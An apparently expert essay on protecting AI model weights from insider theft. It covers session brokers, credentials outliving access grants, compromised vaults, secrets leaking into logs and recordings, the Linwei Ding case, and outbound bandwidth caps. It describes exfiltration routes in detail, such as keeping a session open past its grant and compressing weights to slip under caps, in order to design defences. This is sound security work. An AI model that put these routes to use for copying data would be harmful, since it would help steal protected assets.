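Boundary can inject credentials into SSH and Windows remote desktop sessions. For other systems, it can hide the network route but not the credential.

When an operator connects to a database of experiment results, Boundary displays the database username and password, so the organisation should have Vault create a temporary database account for each session. The operator could still paste the password into a second program while the session is open, but if the database accepts connections only from Boundary's workers, that program must go through Boundary too. Teleport can create a database user for a session and disable or delete it when the session ends.

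Many organisations run training jobs on Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises programs across a large group of machines. Engineers control it by sending requests to a central interface instead of logging in to each machine. Boundary treats this interface as an ordinary network service, so the operator receives the token. A Teleport role can limit an operator to particular Kubernetes resources and actions. One action, `exec`, runs commands inside a container, the isolated environment in which Kubernetes runs a program. Permission to use `exec` on a training job is roughly equivalent to having a command line on a machine with the weights in memory, whatever the role is called.

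Teleport's sample role also places the operator in `system:masters`, the Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. The role is only an example of the format, but a team that starts from it should change that line first.

Many organisations keep checkpoints in cloud storage, where the operator's program usually signs each request with an access key, so there is no login session to inject a credential into. Vault can create an AWS key for one grant and delete it when the grant ends, but the program holds the key until then. To hide the key from the operator, the organisation needs a proxy that signs the requests instead.

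Separate requests are easier to cut off than an SSH connection. The storage service checks the key on every request, so deleting the key soon stops new ones. A program normally copies a checkpoint of several terabytes in many pieces, so losing the key halfway through would stop it from fetching the rest, although a piece already on its way might still arrive.

### A session that outlives its grant

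Suppose the engineer's grant runs from 11:00 to 13:00, and they open an SSH session at 12:55. Boundary uses its default settings, and Vault issues certificates that last five minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | The grant begins |
| 12:55 | Boundary checks the engineer's permissions, and the worker logs in to the node |
| 13:00 | The approval service removes the engineer's permission and the certificate expires, but the session stays open |
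| 20:55 | Boundary closes the session |

Boundary checks permissions only when it creates a session, so later changes do not affect open sessions, according to HashiCorp's *Sessions*. Sessions can last up to eight hours by default, according to HashiCorp's *Administrative governance*. An engineer who opens a session five minutes before the grant ends can therefore keep access for 7 hours and 55 minutes afterward. At 10 gigabits per second, that is long enough to copy a two-terabyte checkpoint 17 times.

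An open session continues after the certificate expires because the node checks the certificate only at login. During login, the node and the worker also agree on temporary encryption keys that protect everything they send afterwards, so neither side needs the certificate again. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, works in a similar way. Moskowitz (2017), in *Existing connections on certification expires*, quotes Viktor Dukhovni's explanation on an OpenSSL mailing list that an authenticated connection continues until one side chooses to disconnect. Citrix tells administrators of its network equipment that existing connections continue even after they replace a certificate that may have leaked. To end those connections immediately, they have to disable and re-enable the service.

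So something has to close the connection deliberately. The session should end when the grant ends or when it reaches its own maximum length, whichever comes first. Boundary sets the maximum length per target, not per grant. Reducing it to one hour would end the example session at 13:55, still 55 minutes too late. The approval service should tell Boundary to cancel the session at 13:00. It could also create a temporary target for each grant and delete it when the grant ends, because Boundary forcibly closes a session when its target is deleted. The short maximum is still useful because it limits the session if the approval service crashes before cancelling it.

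Teleport has a setting that disconnects users when their certificates expire, but the sample role has it switched off. Turning it on solves the problem only if the certificate expires at the same time as the grant.

Administrators can also end access early with a lock, which Teleport's *Session and Identity Locking* describes. A lock on one access request closes every connection that uses the privileges from that request. However, the lock has to reach the parts of Teleport that carry the connections. By default, a part that has lost contact with the central service keeps using the last locks it received, so it could leave a suspicious session open. A strict mode ends all affected sessions when the locks may be out of date, but if the central service fails, this also disconnects the engineers trying to repair it. Administrators can choose the mode for each role, so it seems reasonable to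 use strict mode for the checkpoint store and the default for node repair.

A program that the operator started in the background may keep running on the node after the broker closes the connection, and it may have its own connection to another machine. The node should therefore stop every process that belongs to the session's account. A dishonest administrator could hide a process from this cleanup, which is another reason to reinstall a node before returning it to the pool.

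An organisation can test all this in ten minutes. A tester opens a session five minutes before a test grant ends and starts a harmless background program. A minute after the grant ends, the connection should be closed and the program should have stopped.

### What injection protects, and what it does not

In an injected session, the operator never sees the node's password, so they cannot reuse it later, lend it to a colleague, or be tricked into typing it on a fake login page. This is especially useful for shared administrator passwords that the organisation rarely changes.

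Injection has a smaller benefit if the organisation already uses dynamic credentials, because a brokered credential stops working when Vault revokes it at the end of the session. Injection then mainly adds protection while the session is open. An operator who has a brokered credential could use it to open a second connection from another computer and bypass the recorded session, if the network provides a route around the broker.

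As BeyondTrust says, injection leaves no password to capture even if someone has compromised the user's workstation. But an intruder who controls the workstation can type commands into the open session. They can also steal the operator's login to the broker, as with the seven-day token.

Injection does not limit what the operator can do during the session. An administrator may find other secrets on the node (covered in the next section), or add a personal SSH key to it and return the following week without going through Boundary. A simple network rule that allows SSH connections to the node only from the workers makes that key much harder to use, so the rule deserves as much attention as the vault.

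### When attackers compromise the vault or the broker

Injection keeps secrets off many laptops but makes the compromise of a few central machines more damaging. Instead of stealing passwords from engineers one at a time, an intruder can attack the vault that stores or creates them all. The broker is nearly as valuable a target. Its controller can request credentials, and its workers can read everything that passes through an injected SSH session, because they decrypt the traffic on one side and encrypt it again on the other.

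In December 2024, BeyondTrust discovered that an intruder had stolen one of its infrastructure keys. The intruder used the key to reset passwords in Remote Support, a hosted service for controlling computers remotely. The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) reports that the breach affected 17 customers, including the US Treasury. According to a Treasury letter quoted by The Stack, the intruder reached some staff workstations and unclassified documents. Better password habits at the Treasury would not have prevented this, because the stolen key belonged to its supplier.

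BeyondTrust revoked the key, suspended the customer systems it knew the intruder had reached, and provided replacements. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, said in January that it had seen no sign of harm to other federal agencies. BeyondTrust found no effect on its other products, including its session broker, Privileged Remote Access, according to WA SOC's *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025). The case is still relevant to brokers because Remote Support can also open sessions on customers' machines.

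In August 2025, researchers at Cyata, an identity security company, published 14 flaws in two vaults, HashiCorp's Vault and CyberArk's Conjur. Nine were in Vault, and SecurityWeek reports that some allowed an attacker to take over the whole system. The Hacker News (2025) reports that flaws across the two products could also let an attacker impersonate users and steal the token with unrestricted rights. Both suppliers had fixed the flaws by the time Cyata published them. CyberArk said it knew of no attacks using the flaws in its product.

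Attackers exploited a flaw that BeyondTrust announced on February 6, 2026. It affected both Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access, and allowed someone without an account to run commands on the broker. Help Net Security's *BeyondTrust fixes easy-to-exploit pre-auth RCE vulnerability in remote access tools (CVE-2026-1731)* (2026) lists data theft and loss of service among the possible results. Researchers found about 8,500 customer-run installations on the internet that might be vulnerable, according to Rapid7 (2026). CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on February 13. Qualys' *CISA Added BeyondTrust Vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog (CVE-2026-1731)* (2026) reports that CISA urged users to install the fix before February 16, and that BeyondTrust was helping a limited number of customers respond to attempted attacks.

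The two BeyondTrust cases support different conclusions about whether to use a hosted broker. On February 2, 2026, BeyondTrust fixed its hosted systems, four days before the announcement, while customers who ran their own had to install the update themselves. In 2024, the victims were the hosted customers. For access to model weights, running the broker inside the organisation's own network seems safer, but only if it has staff who can update the broker within a day or two.

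### Protecting the vault and the broker

The organisation can make a broker harder to attack by putting it on a network that only company devices can reach. If part of the system must face the internet, the signing key should be kept in a different part. GitLab's *Teleport Administration* describes a setup in which only the proxy is exposed and a separate service issues the certificates. An intruder who takes over the proxy can interfere with the sessions passing through it, but still has to break into the other service to get the signing key.

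Patching a worker may disconnect everyone who is using it. With at least two workers, administrators can send new sessions to one, wait for the sessions on the other to finish, and then patch that one. The wait should have a strict limit if attackers are already using the flaw being patched, because losing an hour of repair work is better than leaving the broker vulnerable overnight.

Splitting the unsealing key among custodians protects a vault while it is switched off. The vault encrypts everything it stores and starts up sealed, so it cannot decrypt its data until custodians supply the key. The two-piece method described earlier would lock the vault permanently if one custodian lost a piece. A threshold scheme avoids this by creating more pieces than are needed to rebuild the key.

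In a small example, any two of three custodians can recover the key, which is 5. All arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The software picks a random number, 3, and forms the line *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*. The custodians receive *f*(1) = 8, *f*(2) = 0 and *f*(3) = 3. If the first and third combine their values, they find that the line changes by 3 − 8 = −5 over two steps, which is the same as 6 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3, and the key is 8 − 3 = 5. One custodian alone learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is exactly one line through that custodian's point. Real systems use much larger numbers, and can require three or more people by replacing the line with a curve.

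This protects against a thief who takes the vault's disk or a backup. It does not protect a running vault, because the vault must keep a usable key in memory to answer requests. The vault also cannot restart until enough custodians respond, even at night, so the emergency accounts should not depend on it.

The administrators of the broker and the vault should be different people. Otherwise, one person can release a credential, use it to open a session and perhaps change how that session is recorded. Products do not always separate these roles by default. In BeyondTrust's Privileged Remote Access, anyone who administers the product automatically gets permission to administer its vault and view all the vault's activity reports. To separate the roles, an organisation can keep the number of full administrators very small and give other staff only the permissions they need. It could also use a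 separate vault. Someone on the security team should be able to lock sessions without being able to grant access.

The organisation also needs a plan for replacing everything in a compromised vault. Administrators can easily revoke dynamic credentials in groups, but they then have to change each static password on the machine that uses it, which is much faster if they already have a list. A stolen signing key is worse, because the thief can create new certificates until every node stops trusting that key. Teleport's *Certificate Authority Rotation* describes replacing signing keys in phases to give administrators time to update their systems, and advises them to be ready to reverse the change. Administrators should practise on a few test nodes first, since a mistake on the whole cluster could lock out the engineers.

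## Secrets in running jobs, logs and session recordings

A session broker hides the password for a node, but the job running on that node has its own credentials. A training job reads data from one store, saves checkpoints to another, downloads code from a repository and sends measurements to a tracking service. Each connection needs a credential, often a key that someone pasted into the job's settings months ago. An engineer who logs in to find out why the job has stalled may therefore be able to read its key to the checkpoint store, although nobody approved that access.

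### What people can read on a node

A job usually receives its credentials as files or environment variables, which are settings the system passes to a program at startup. The program needs each credential in readable form to use it. *Kubernetes Secrets Management*, published by the vault vendor Akeyless, warns that anyone with unrestricted rights on a Kubernetes node can see any secrets on it.

Kubernetes has an object for storing credentials, called a Secret, but its default protection is weak. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the software stores Secrets unencrypted unless an administrator changes the setting. It encodes them in Base64, which anyone can reverse without a key. A user who can start a job that uses a Secret can also see its value, even if the cluster's rules forbid that user from reading it directly. Many researchers can start jobs, so an organisation that counts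 only its administrators will underestimate how many people can obtain these credentials.

The same key also tends to be stored in several places on a machine. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, analyses what the Shai-Hulud 2 malware collected from 6,943 computers. The malware found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Of the computers, 59% were shared servers for building and testing software, which are more like training nodes than personal laptops are.

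### Giving each job its own identity

The best remedy is to stop storing keys in jobs. With workload identity, the cluster confirms which job is making a request, and the job receives a temporary token instead of a permanent key. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* explains how this works in Google's hosted version of Kubernetes:

1. An administrator gives a named job identity permission to use one storage bucket, a container for files.
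2. When the job needs the bucket, its software requests a token from a small server program on the same node.
3. That program obtains a signed statement of the job's identity from Kubernetes.
4. It exchanges the statement for an access token, which lasts one hour by default.
5. The job sends the token with its request, and Google checks the permission from step 1.

If a training run lasts 90 days, someone who copies a stored key on the first day can use it for the rest of the run, and probably afterwards, since people forget to remove old keys. A copied token stops working within an hour. An administrator on the node may still be able to obtain new tokens in the job's name, but only while they have access to it.

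The token should have narrow permissions as well as a short lifetime. A job must read its own latest checkpoint to recover from a failure, but it doesn't need to read another model's. Giving each run its own bucket makes this limit easy to enforce.

If two clusters belong to the same Google Cloud project, Google treats identities with the same name as one identity. Someone who controls a test cluster in the same project as a production cluster could therefore create an identity with the same name as the production job's and read that job's checkpoints. Google Cloud recommends separate projects or distinct names. Separate projects seem safer because nobody has to remember a naming rule.

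Google's token exchange accepts 6,000 requests a minute, so a very large job that starts on 9,000 nodes at once could have a third of its requests refused in the first minute. The program on each node also needs a few seconds before it can answer a new job. Jobs should retry after these errors, because otherwise an engineer may put the stored key back to avoid them.

Organisations that run their own clusters can use SPIFFE, an open standard for job identities, and SPIRE, software that implements it. CNCF TAG Security's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* describes short-lived identity documents that jobs receive just in time. HashiCorp points out that an identity document does not determine what the job may do. Vault can determine this and then issue a dynamic credential like those in the previous section.

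### Keeping keys away from administrators

Some keys, such as one that protects archived checkpoints, have to last for years. A key service can hold such a key and use it on request without releasing it. Sending terabytes of weights through the service would be slow, so organisations generally encrypt each checkpoint with its own data key and have the service encrypt that data key with a long-lived master key. To load a checkpoint, the job sends the encrypted data key to the service, which decrypts it and sends it back. Because the master key never reaches the node, an administrator there may be able to read the checkpoint in use, but not every other checkpoint in the archive.

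OpenAI said in its 2024 account that it used key management services and limited which jobs and users could retrieve or change secrets. A job that retrieves a secret then has a copy that an administrator might find.

Organisations should also limit who can open a command line inside a running job. Engineers can often start diagnosing a stalled run with a tool that reports which process is waiting but can't run arbitrary commands. If that isn't enough, they can request a grant to open a command line. The Kubernetes documentation recommends giving a Secret only to the containers that need it, so that a monitoring program in the same job doesn't receive the storage credential. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises running programs with powerful permissions on few nodes and keeping them away from less trusted programs.

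Anyone who controls a job's start-up script also controls its credentials. OpenAI restricted who could create, open or start the automated pipelines for its infrastructure because the service running them had access to secrets. A training organisation should restrict the scripts for its most sensitive runs in the same way.

The people who administer the cluster should not administer its encryption keys. Kubernetes can encrypt stored Secrets with a key held by its central server, but Datadog Security Labs questions in *Kubernetes security fundamentals part 8* whether this is worth the effort, for example when that server and the database share a machine. An intruder on that machine could get both the key and the encrypted Secrets. If another team keeps the key in a separate service, a cluster administrator who copies the database cannot read the Secrets in it. A small company without two teams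 can at least require a second person to approve changes to the key service's rules.

### How secrets get into logs

Suppose an upload fails and the storage library prints an error containing the whole request, including the access token. Software copies the error to the central log store, its search index and a backup. An automatic alert posts the last few lines in a chat channel, and an engineer pastes them into a repair ticket. The token is now in five places besides the node, and hundreds of people may be able to read it in some of them.

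Training programs often print all their settings at the start so that researchers can reproduce the run, which can expose any key among them. Engineers also type passwords as part of commands, and the shell saves those commands in its history.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 "skills", add-on packages that give AI agents instructions and code for particular tasks. It found 1,371 vulnerabilities that developers had introduced through carelessness, 1,007 of them by printing information, typically for debugging. These leaks are especially serious for agents because the printed text enters the model's context, but the habit is just as common among people who write training code.

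GitGuardian found that 28% of the internal leaks it recorded in 2025 occurred entirely outside code, in chat, tickets and shared documents. It rated 57% of these as critical, compared with 44% of those found only in code. GitGuardian attributes the difference partly to people sharing credentials during urgent repairs. It assigned the ratings itself, but its explanation is convincing, and training clusters often need urgent repairs.

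### Prevention, redaction and scanning

Prevention works best because a job without a stored key has less to leak, and a token in a log is harmless once it expires. Programs can also log only approved settings, so a new setting stays out of the log until someone decides it is safe.

Redaction filters replace secrets with asterisks before software saves the log. They can search for known secrets or for patterns, such as the prefix that a provider puts on all its keys. They fail when a secret appears in an unexpected form. For example, the unrealistically short password `key` becomes `a2V5` in Base64, but many programs join a username and password before encoding them, and `bob:key` becomes `Ym9iOmtleQ==`. A filter that searches for both `key` and `a2V5` would miss that string. Filters can also miss a secret split across two lines or a password that looks like an ordinary word.

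In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) reported that 67% of the exposed credentials they found on public websites were in plain text, 18% in escaped Unicode (which replaces characters with numeric codes) and 15% in Base64. A plain-text filter would have missed a third of them. The proportions in training logs may differ, and the researchers' software could not detect every encoding.

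Scanning existing logs for secrets catches some of what redaction missed, but it also produces many false alarms. In *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026), a scanner flagged at least one secret in 76.9% of the software images tested. When the researchers checked a sample of the detections, 99.7% were not credentials.

Training logs probably have this problem too. The scanner that Demir and colleagues used treated any 40-character hexadecimal string as a possible GitHub token. Git identifies code versions with strings of the same form, and careful researchers record the code version for every run.

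A scanner can reduce false alarms by testing whether the provider accepts a suspected key. This doesn't work for an internal database password, which no outside provider can check. GitGuardian estimates that teams prioritising only confirmed secrets miss 46% of the critical ones. The company sells a different method of setting priorities, so the exact figure deserves some caution. A sensible order is to handle confirmed secrets first, then anything that appears to belong to the vault, the broker or the checkpoint store.

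### How long leaked secrets keep working

Demir and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how many leaked credentials still worked and what their owners did when told. They scanned a September 2025 archive of fully loaded pages from about ten million websites. They tested possible credentials for 14 services with harmless requests, such as asking AWS which account a key belonged to. They found 1,748 working credentials among about two million candidates, including 283 for AWS and 181 for OpenAI.

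The 119 GitHub tokens gave access to 9,720 code repositories, and one token alone gave access to 3,496 of them. The credentials had been public for 12 months on average.

The researchers then notified the owners and checked every day for two weeks. Exposures on the websites fell by 50%, from 1,405 to 706, but the number of credentials that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had taken the credential off the page without cancelling it. After about six months, the number of working credentials had fallen further, to 660, but exposures had risen to 1,019. The researchers think owners probably put credentials back by accident.

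The study examined public web pages and tested only 14 services, so a laboratory cannot use it to estimate how many secrets its own internal logs contain. It is still good evidence that people often mistake removing a secret for fixing the leak. GitGuardian's data support this. When it retested credentials that had leaked on public GitHub and worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

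### Responding to a leaked secret

An organisation should revoke a leaked credential before deleting it from the logs, because deletion doesn't remove copies that people or programs have already made. Chen and colleagues found that secrets removed from 107 original code repositories remained in more than 50 independent copies.

Teams hesitate to revoke a credential because doing so may stop the jobs or services that use it. If nobody appears to be misusing the credential, an engineer can issue a new one, move the job to it and revoke the old one within a few minutes, provided the team has practised. If someone is misusing it, the engineer should revoke it immediately and let the job fail. A job that saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes loses at most half an hour of work. On 10,000 accelerators, at the invented price of $2 an hour each used earlier, that work costs $10,000, and restarting the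 job adds to the cost.

The security team should then check whether the credential has been used since the leak, using the records of the system that accepted it. The team should keep a restricted copy of the log as evidence before deleting the secret from the log store, search index, tickets and chat. Someone also has to fix the code that printed the secret, or it will print the replacement too.

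### What session recordings capture

Secrets also accumulate in session recordings. Organisations record privileged sessions to find out what an operator did, and the common recording methods capture different things.

| Method | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text recording | What appeared on the command line, with its timing | Typed passwords that the screen does not show; actions inside a script |
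| Video | The screen of a remote desktop | Keystrokes, and programs running out of sight |
| Command log | Programs that ran on the node during the session | What the operator saw |

Teleport's *Session recording* warns that an operator can hide commands from a text recording, such as by running a script from disk. Teleport also offers a command log that uses a Linux feature to record which programs actually ran in each session. But a dishonest administrator may be able to switch off logging on the node, so the node should send each event elsewhere immediately, and the security team should receive an alert if events stop while a session is open.

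File transfers are a serious gap in session recording. *SSH Session Recording for Audit and Compliance* says that Pomerium's broker records only interactive command lines, so a transfer leaves no recording. HashiCorp's *Session recording* says that Boundary records transfers but its player does not show them. An investigator who watches only the playback could miss a theft of files.

Boundary saves everything that passes between the operator and the node. HashiCorp estimates that sending 50 megabytes creates a recording of about 50.1 megabytes. If an engineer copied a two-terabyte checkpoint through a recorded session, and the worker had enough disk space, the recording store would contain another copy of the weights.

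### Who may read recordings, and who may change them

Recordings therefore need protection. Even an ordinary one may show a password, samples of training data or a research idea. Operators should not have general access to recordings, and a reviewer should need a grant to read those from the checkpoint store. Pomerium recommends separate accounts for writing and reading recordings, with a log entry for every playback and download. Comparing those entries with the storage provider's log can reveal someone who read a recording without going through Pomerium.

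The broker should make the recording, because an operator with administrator rights on the node could alter one made there. Boundary records on its worker and moves the file to an external store when the session ends. HashiCorp acknowledges that people can change or delete recordings there without going through Boundary. An older copy of HashiCorp's *Enable session recording on a target* describes a key that Boundary uses to encrypt recordings and check their integrity. The store's administrators should not control that key.

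A key can help reveal tampering but cannot prevent deletion. The organisation can prevent deletion by using write-once storage, where a file cannot be deleted until a set period has passed. In the strictest mode of Amazon's version, nobody can shorten that period. Pomerium suggests testing this with an account that normally has permission to delete files, since an account without that permission would be blocked anyway.

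If a recording in write-once storage contains weights, even the organisation cannot delete that copy. It is better to block file transfers in recorded sessions and move checkpoints with the service account described earlier. Keeping recordings for 90 days instead of several years would also limit the problem, but investigators would have fewer recordings to examine.

The organisation must also decide what happens when recording fails. Teleport has a mode that ends the session if it cannot record an event. This mode is right for the checkpoint store, but emergency accounts need an exception because the recording system may be part of the outage.

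### Reviewing 1,200 hours a month

In the earlier example, sixty staff had 1,200 hours of granted access a month. If they used all of it, a reviewer playing the recordings at eight times normal speed would need 1,200 ÷ 8 = 150 hours. That is about one full-time job, once holidays and meetings are subtracted from the month's 176 working hours. Storage is a much smaller burden, since 1,200 hours take up about 1.4 gigabytes at HashiCorp's estimate of 20 kilobytes per minute of simple command-line work.

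Paying someone to watch every recording would be a poor use of the money, because most show honest people repairing nodes, and at eight times speed a page of output may pass before the reviewer can read it. The organisation could review all 60 of the month's more sensitive sessions and a random tenth of the 240 node repairs. If each session lasts four hours, reviewing them at that speed takes 30 hours for the sensitive sessions and 12 for the repairs, or 42 in total.

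Reviewing a random 10% of sessions gives only a 10% chance of including the one in which a theft occurred. If someone misbehaves in five repair sessions, the chance of reviewing at least one of them rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The reviewer still has to notice the misbehavior, and the weights may already be stolen by then.

Automatic alerts can arrive in time to close the session. The Kubernetes documentation suggests an alert when one user reads several Secrets at once. Another useful rule compares the amount of data in a session with what is normal for that work. A four-hour repair at 20 kilobytes a minute produces about 5 megabytes, so a repair session that has sent 500 megabytes is worth a phone call. This rule does not detect data that leaves the node by another route.

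Alerts also need tuning. If there are 300 sessions a month with 500 commands each, a rule that wrongly flags one command in a thousand produces 150 false alarms a month, or about seven per working day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes 25 hours, more than twice the time spent on the random sample of repairs. The team should start with a few rules for actions that honest operators almost never take, such as stopping the command log or reading another job's Secrets, and close the session automatically when one fires.

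## Copying of weights and logs, and limits on outbound data

An alert that closes a suspicious session stops the operator from reading more files, but it can't recall files the operator has already copied out. The same is true of expiring grants, revoked leases and locks.

Recovering stolen weights would take the cooperation of everyone who holds a copy. A court can order a thief to delete the files, but nobody can prove that there isn't another copy in another country. A thief who has suitable hardware can also run the model without contacting the company, so the company can't shut it off.

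The loss from a stolen checkpoint shrinks with time because the checkpoint never improves, while the company goes on training better models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long a stolen technique stays valuable, which depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon somebody else discovers it independently. For some techniques, that is only weeks. The same reasoning applies to the commercial value of weights, but much less to the risk of misuse, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after better models exist.

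People who favour time-limited access reasonably reply that a short grant leaves less time for copying, and that the record of the request and session may deter anyone who knows about it from stealing.

### How long a copy takes

Whether a short grant leaves too little time depends on the speed of the connection. The copying time in seconds is

*T* = 8*Nb* / (*kr*)

where *N* is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers in the model), *b* is the number of bytes that store each one, *k* is the factor by which the thief has compressed the files, and *r* is the speed in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits.

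A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Without compression, *k* is 1. At 10 gigabits per second, *T* is 8 × 10¹² × 2 ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. Here is the same calculation for slower connections, with the amount that an operator could copy during a four-hour grant:

| Outbound speed | Time to copy 2 TB | Copied in four hours |
|---|---|---|
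| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | Nine complete copies |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 90% of one copy |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 0.9% |
| 0.5 Mbit/s | About a year | 0.045% |

At the fastest of these speeds, access would have to end in less than 27 minutes to prevent a complete copy, and few engineers could diagnose a stalled training run in that time.

In the 1 gigabit row, the operator copies all but a tenth of the checkpoint, and can fetch the rest during the next grant and combine the pieces if they come from the same saved checkpoint. Any check on how much data an operator has taken should therefore add up the total over months, because each session on its own may look unremarkable.

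At 10 megabits per second, the time limit starts to matter. A thief who could copy only during four-hour grants would need 112 of them, which would take nearly two years at five grants a month. This estimate depends on the organisation stopping background programs when a session ends, so that nothing keeps copying between grants.

The faster the connection, the more someone can copy before the time limit expires, and parts of a training cluster have to be fast. If a job must save a two-terabyte checkpoint in two minutes, the link to storage has to carry about 133 gigabits per second. Slowing that link would slow training, but the organisation can slow the links that lead out of the cluster.

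### The Linwei Ding case

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, is the most detailed public evidence from an AI company on whether records and the fear of punishment prevent theft.

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* (2026) summarises evidence that Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the systems Google uses to train and run large models. They covered its custom AI chips, its GPU systems, a network card, the software that lets chips communicate, and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The list does not include model weights.

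While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and then founded his own. He pitched potential investors an AI supercomputer based on copied and adapted Google designs. He downloaded the stolen material to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets* reports that Google became alarmed that month, after Ding allegedly uploaded more files. By then, more than 18 months had passed since the first upload. Google reported the theft and later gave evidence at the trial.

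Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. They expanded the case in February 2025 to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, covering seven categories of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026, after an 11-day trial.

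In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, which made up half of that verdict, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

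The case supports the claim that records are useful, up to a point. Prosecutors could establish what Ding took, when he took it and where he put it, which was enough for convictions that have survived so far. But the evidence was used only after the theft, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the material is gone whichever law applies.

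Deterrence is harder to judge, because the people whom punishment deters never appear in court. The threat of prison plainly didn't deter Ding, who was using an account in his own name and faced up to ten years on each count of theft. His sentence was much lighter than that, although Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes Chhabria calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The standard range was even lower, at zero to six months, and Chhabria said it did not fully reflect how serious the conduct was. Someone who expects to make a fortune from stolen technology might accept a risk of that size.

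Deterrence also depends on the authorities being able to identify and reach the thief. An intruder using an engineer's account leaves the engineer's name in the log, and a foreign intelligence officer has little to fear from a US court. The chance of a call from the security team the next morning probably deters ordinary employees more than the prospect of a trial three years later. This is a stronger argument for reviewing outgoing data promptly than for keeping recordings longer.

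Shorter access grants would probably not have helped Google much. Ding worked on this infrastructure, and companies rarely make engineers request four-hour access to the design documents they use every day.

### Capping outbound data

An outbound data cap limits how much data per second can leave a protected environment. It works on weights because they are so large, and it works even when the person copying them has a valid access grant.

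In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit outgoing traffic, around the systems that hold its model weights. The limits were part of the ASL-3 security standard, which aims to stop sophisticated non-state attackers and which Anthropic first applied when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard involved more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights.

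Anthropic's cap on outbound data works together with detection. Sending the weights out quickly produces an unusual amount of traffic, which security systems can notice and block, while sending them slowly enough to look normal takes much longer, and the thief may make some other mistake in that time. Anthropic did not publish its limits, but said it aimed to lower them until stealing weights before being detected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

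To set a cap, the company's staff had to find out which systems were sending data out and why, and the company reported that this also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Other organisations would probably benefit as much, since an unexplained 50 megabits per second going to a forgotten backup service is worth finding even if nobody is stealing weights.

Thiergart and colleagues go further in the SL5 draft, where control SC-7(10) requires hardware to enforce the cap on all data leaving a weight enclave. The cap should therefore hold even if nobody detects the theft. They also call for traffic monitoring and checks for data hidden in legitimate output, but they rely on the hardware cap to limit the loss if those measures fail.

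Enforcing the cap in hardware matters because an administrator with privileged access may be able to change a setting on an ordinary firewall, and would need to remove the cap for only 27 minutes. The organisation should treat permission to change the cap like permission to change the approval service, and require two approvers from outside the team that runs it.

### How low the cap has to be

Rearranging the formula gives the cap on outbound traffic for any chosen copying time. For an uncompressed two-terabyte copy to take a year, the cap has to be about 0.5 megabits per second, which is slower than home broadband was twenty years ago.

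If an attacker can compress the weights, the cap on outbound data must be lower. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) found that compression of 16 times or more was feasible in experiments on small models. If that also holds for a trillion-parameter model, *k* rises to 16 and the cap for a one-year copy falls to about 32 kilobits per second.

If an organisation's security team has a 1% chance each day of noticing a theft in progress, the chance that the thief remains unnoticed for *d* days is 0.99 to the power of *d*.

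| Cap | Compression | Copying time | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | None | 18.5 days | 83% |
| 0.5 Mbit/s | None | 370 days | 2% |
| 0.5 Mbit/s | 16 times | 23 days | 79% |
| 32 kbit/s | 16 times | About a year | 3% |

The 1% figure is invented, and real detection doesn't happen at a constant rate. But a team that set its cap based only on the files' size on disk would gain almost nothing over a cap twenty times looser.

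Thiergart and colleagues state that limits on outbound data depend on the weights being much larger than the output that legitimately has to cross the boundary. If they are not, the organisation needs other controls. A public chatbot service can easily break this assumption. If a million users each receive 30 kilobytes of text a day, the service sends out two terabytes in 67 days, so a cap that allows this traffic could not prevent someone from copying two terabytes of weights within a year.

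A training cluster fits the assumption better, because most of its heavy traffic is internal and the people repairing it need little bandwidth. At HashiCorp's estimate of 20 kilobytes a minute, simple command-line work uses 2.7 kilobits per second. The roughly seven grants open at once in the earlier example would need about 19 kilobits per second, which is below the 32-kilobit cap. Remote desktop sessions and large diagnostic files would need more than the cap allows.

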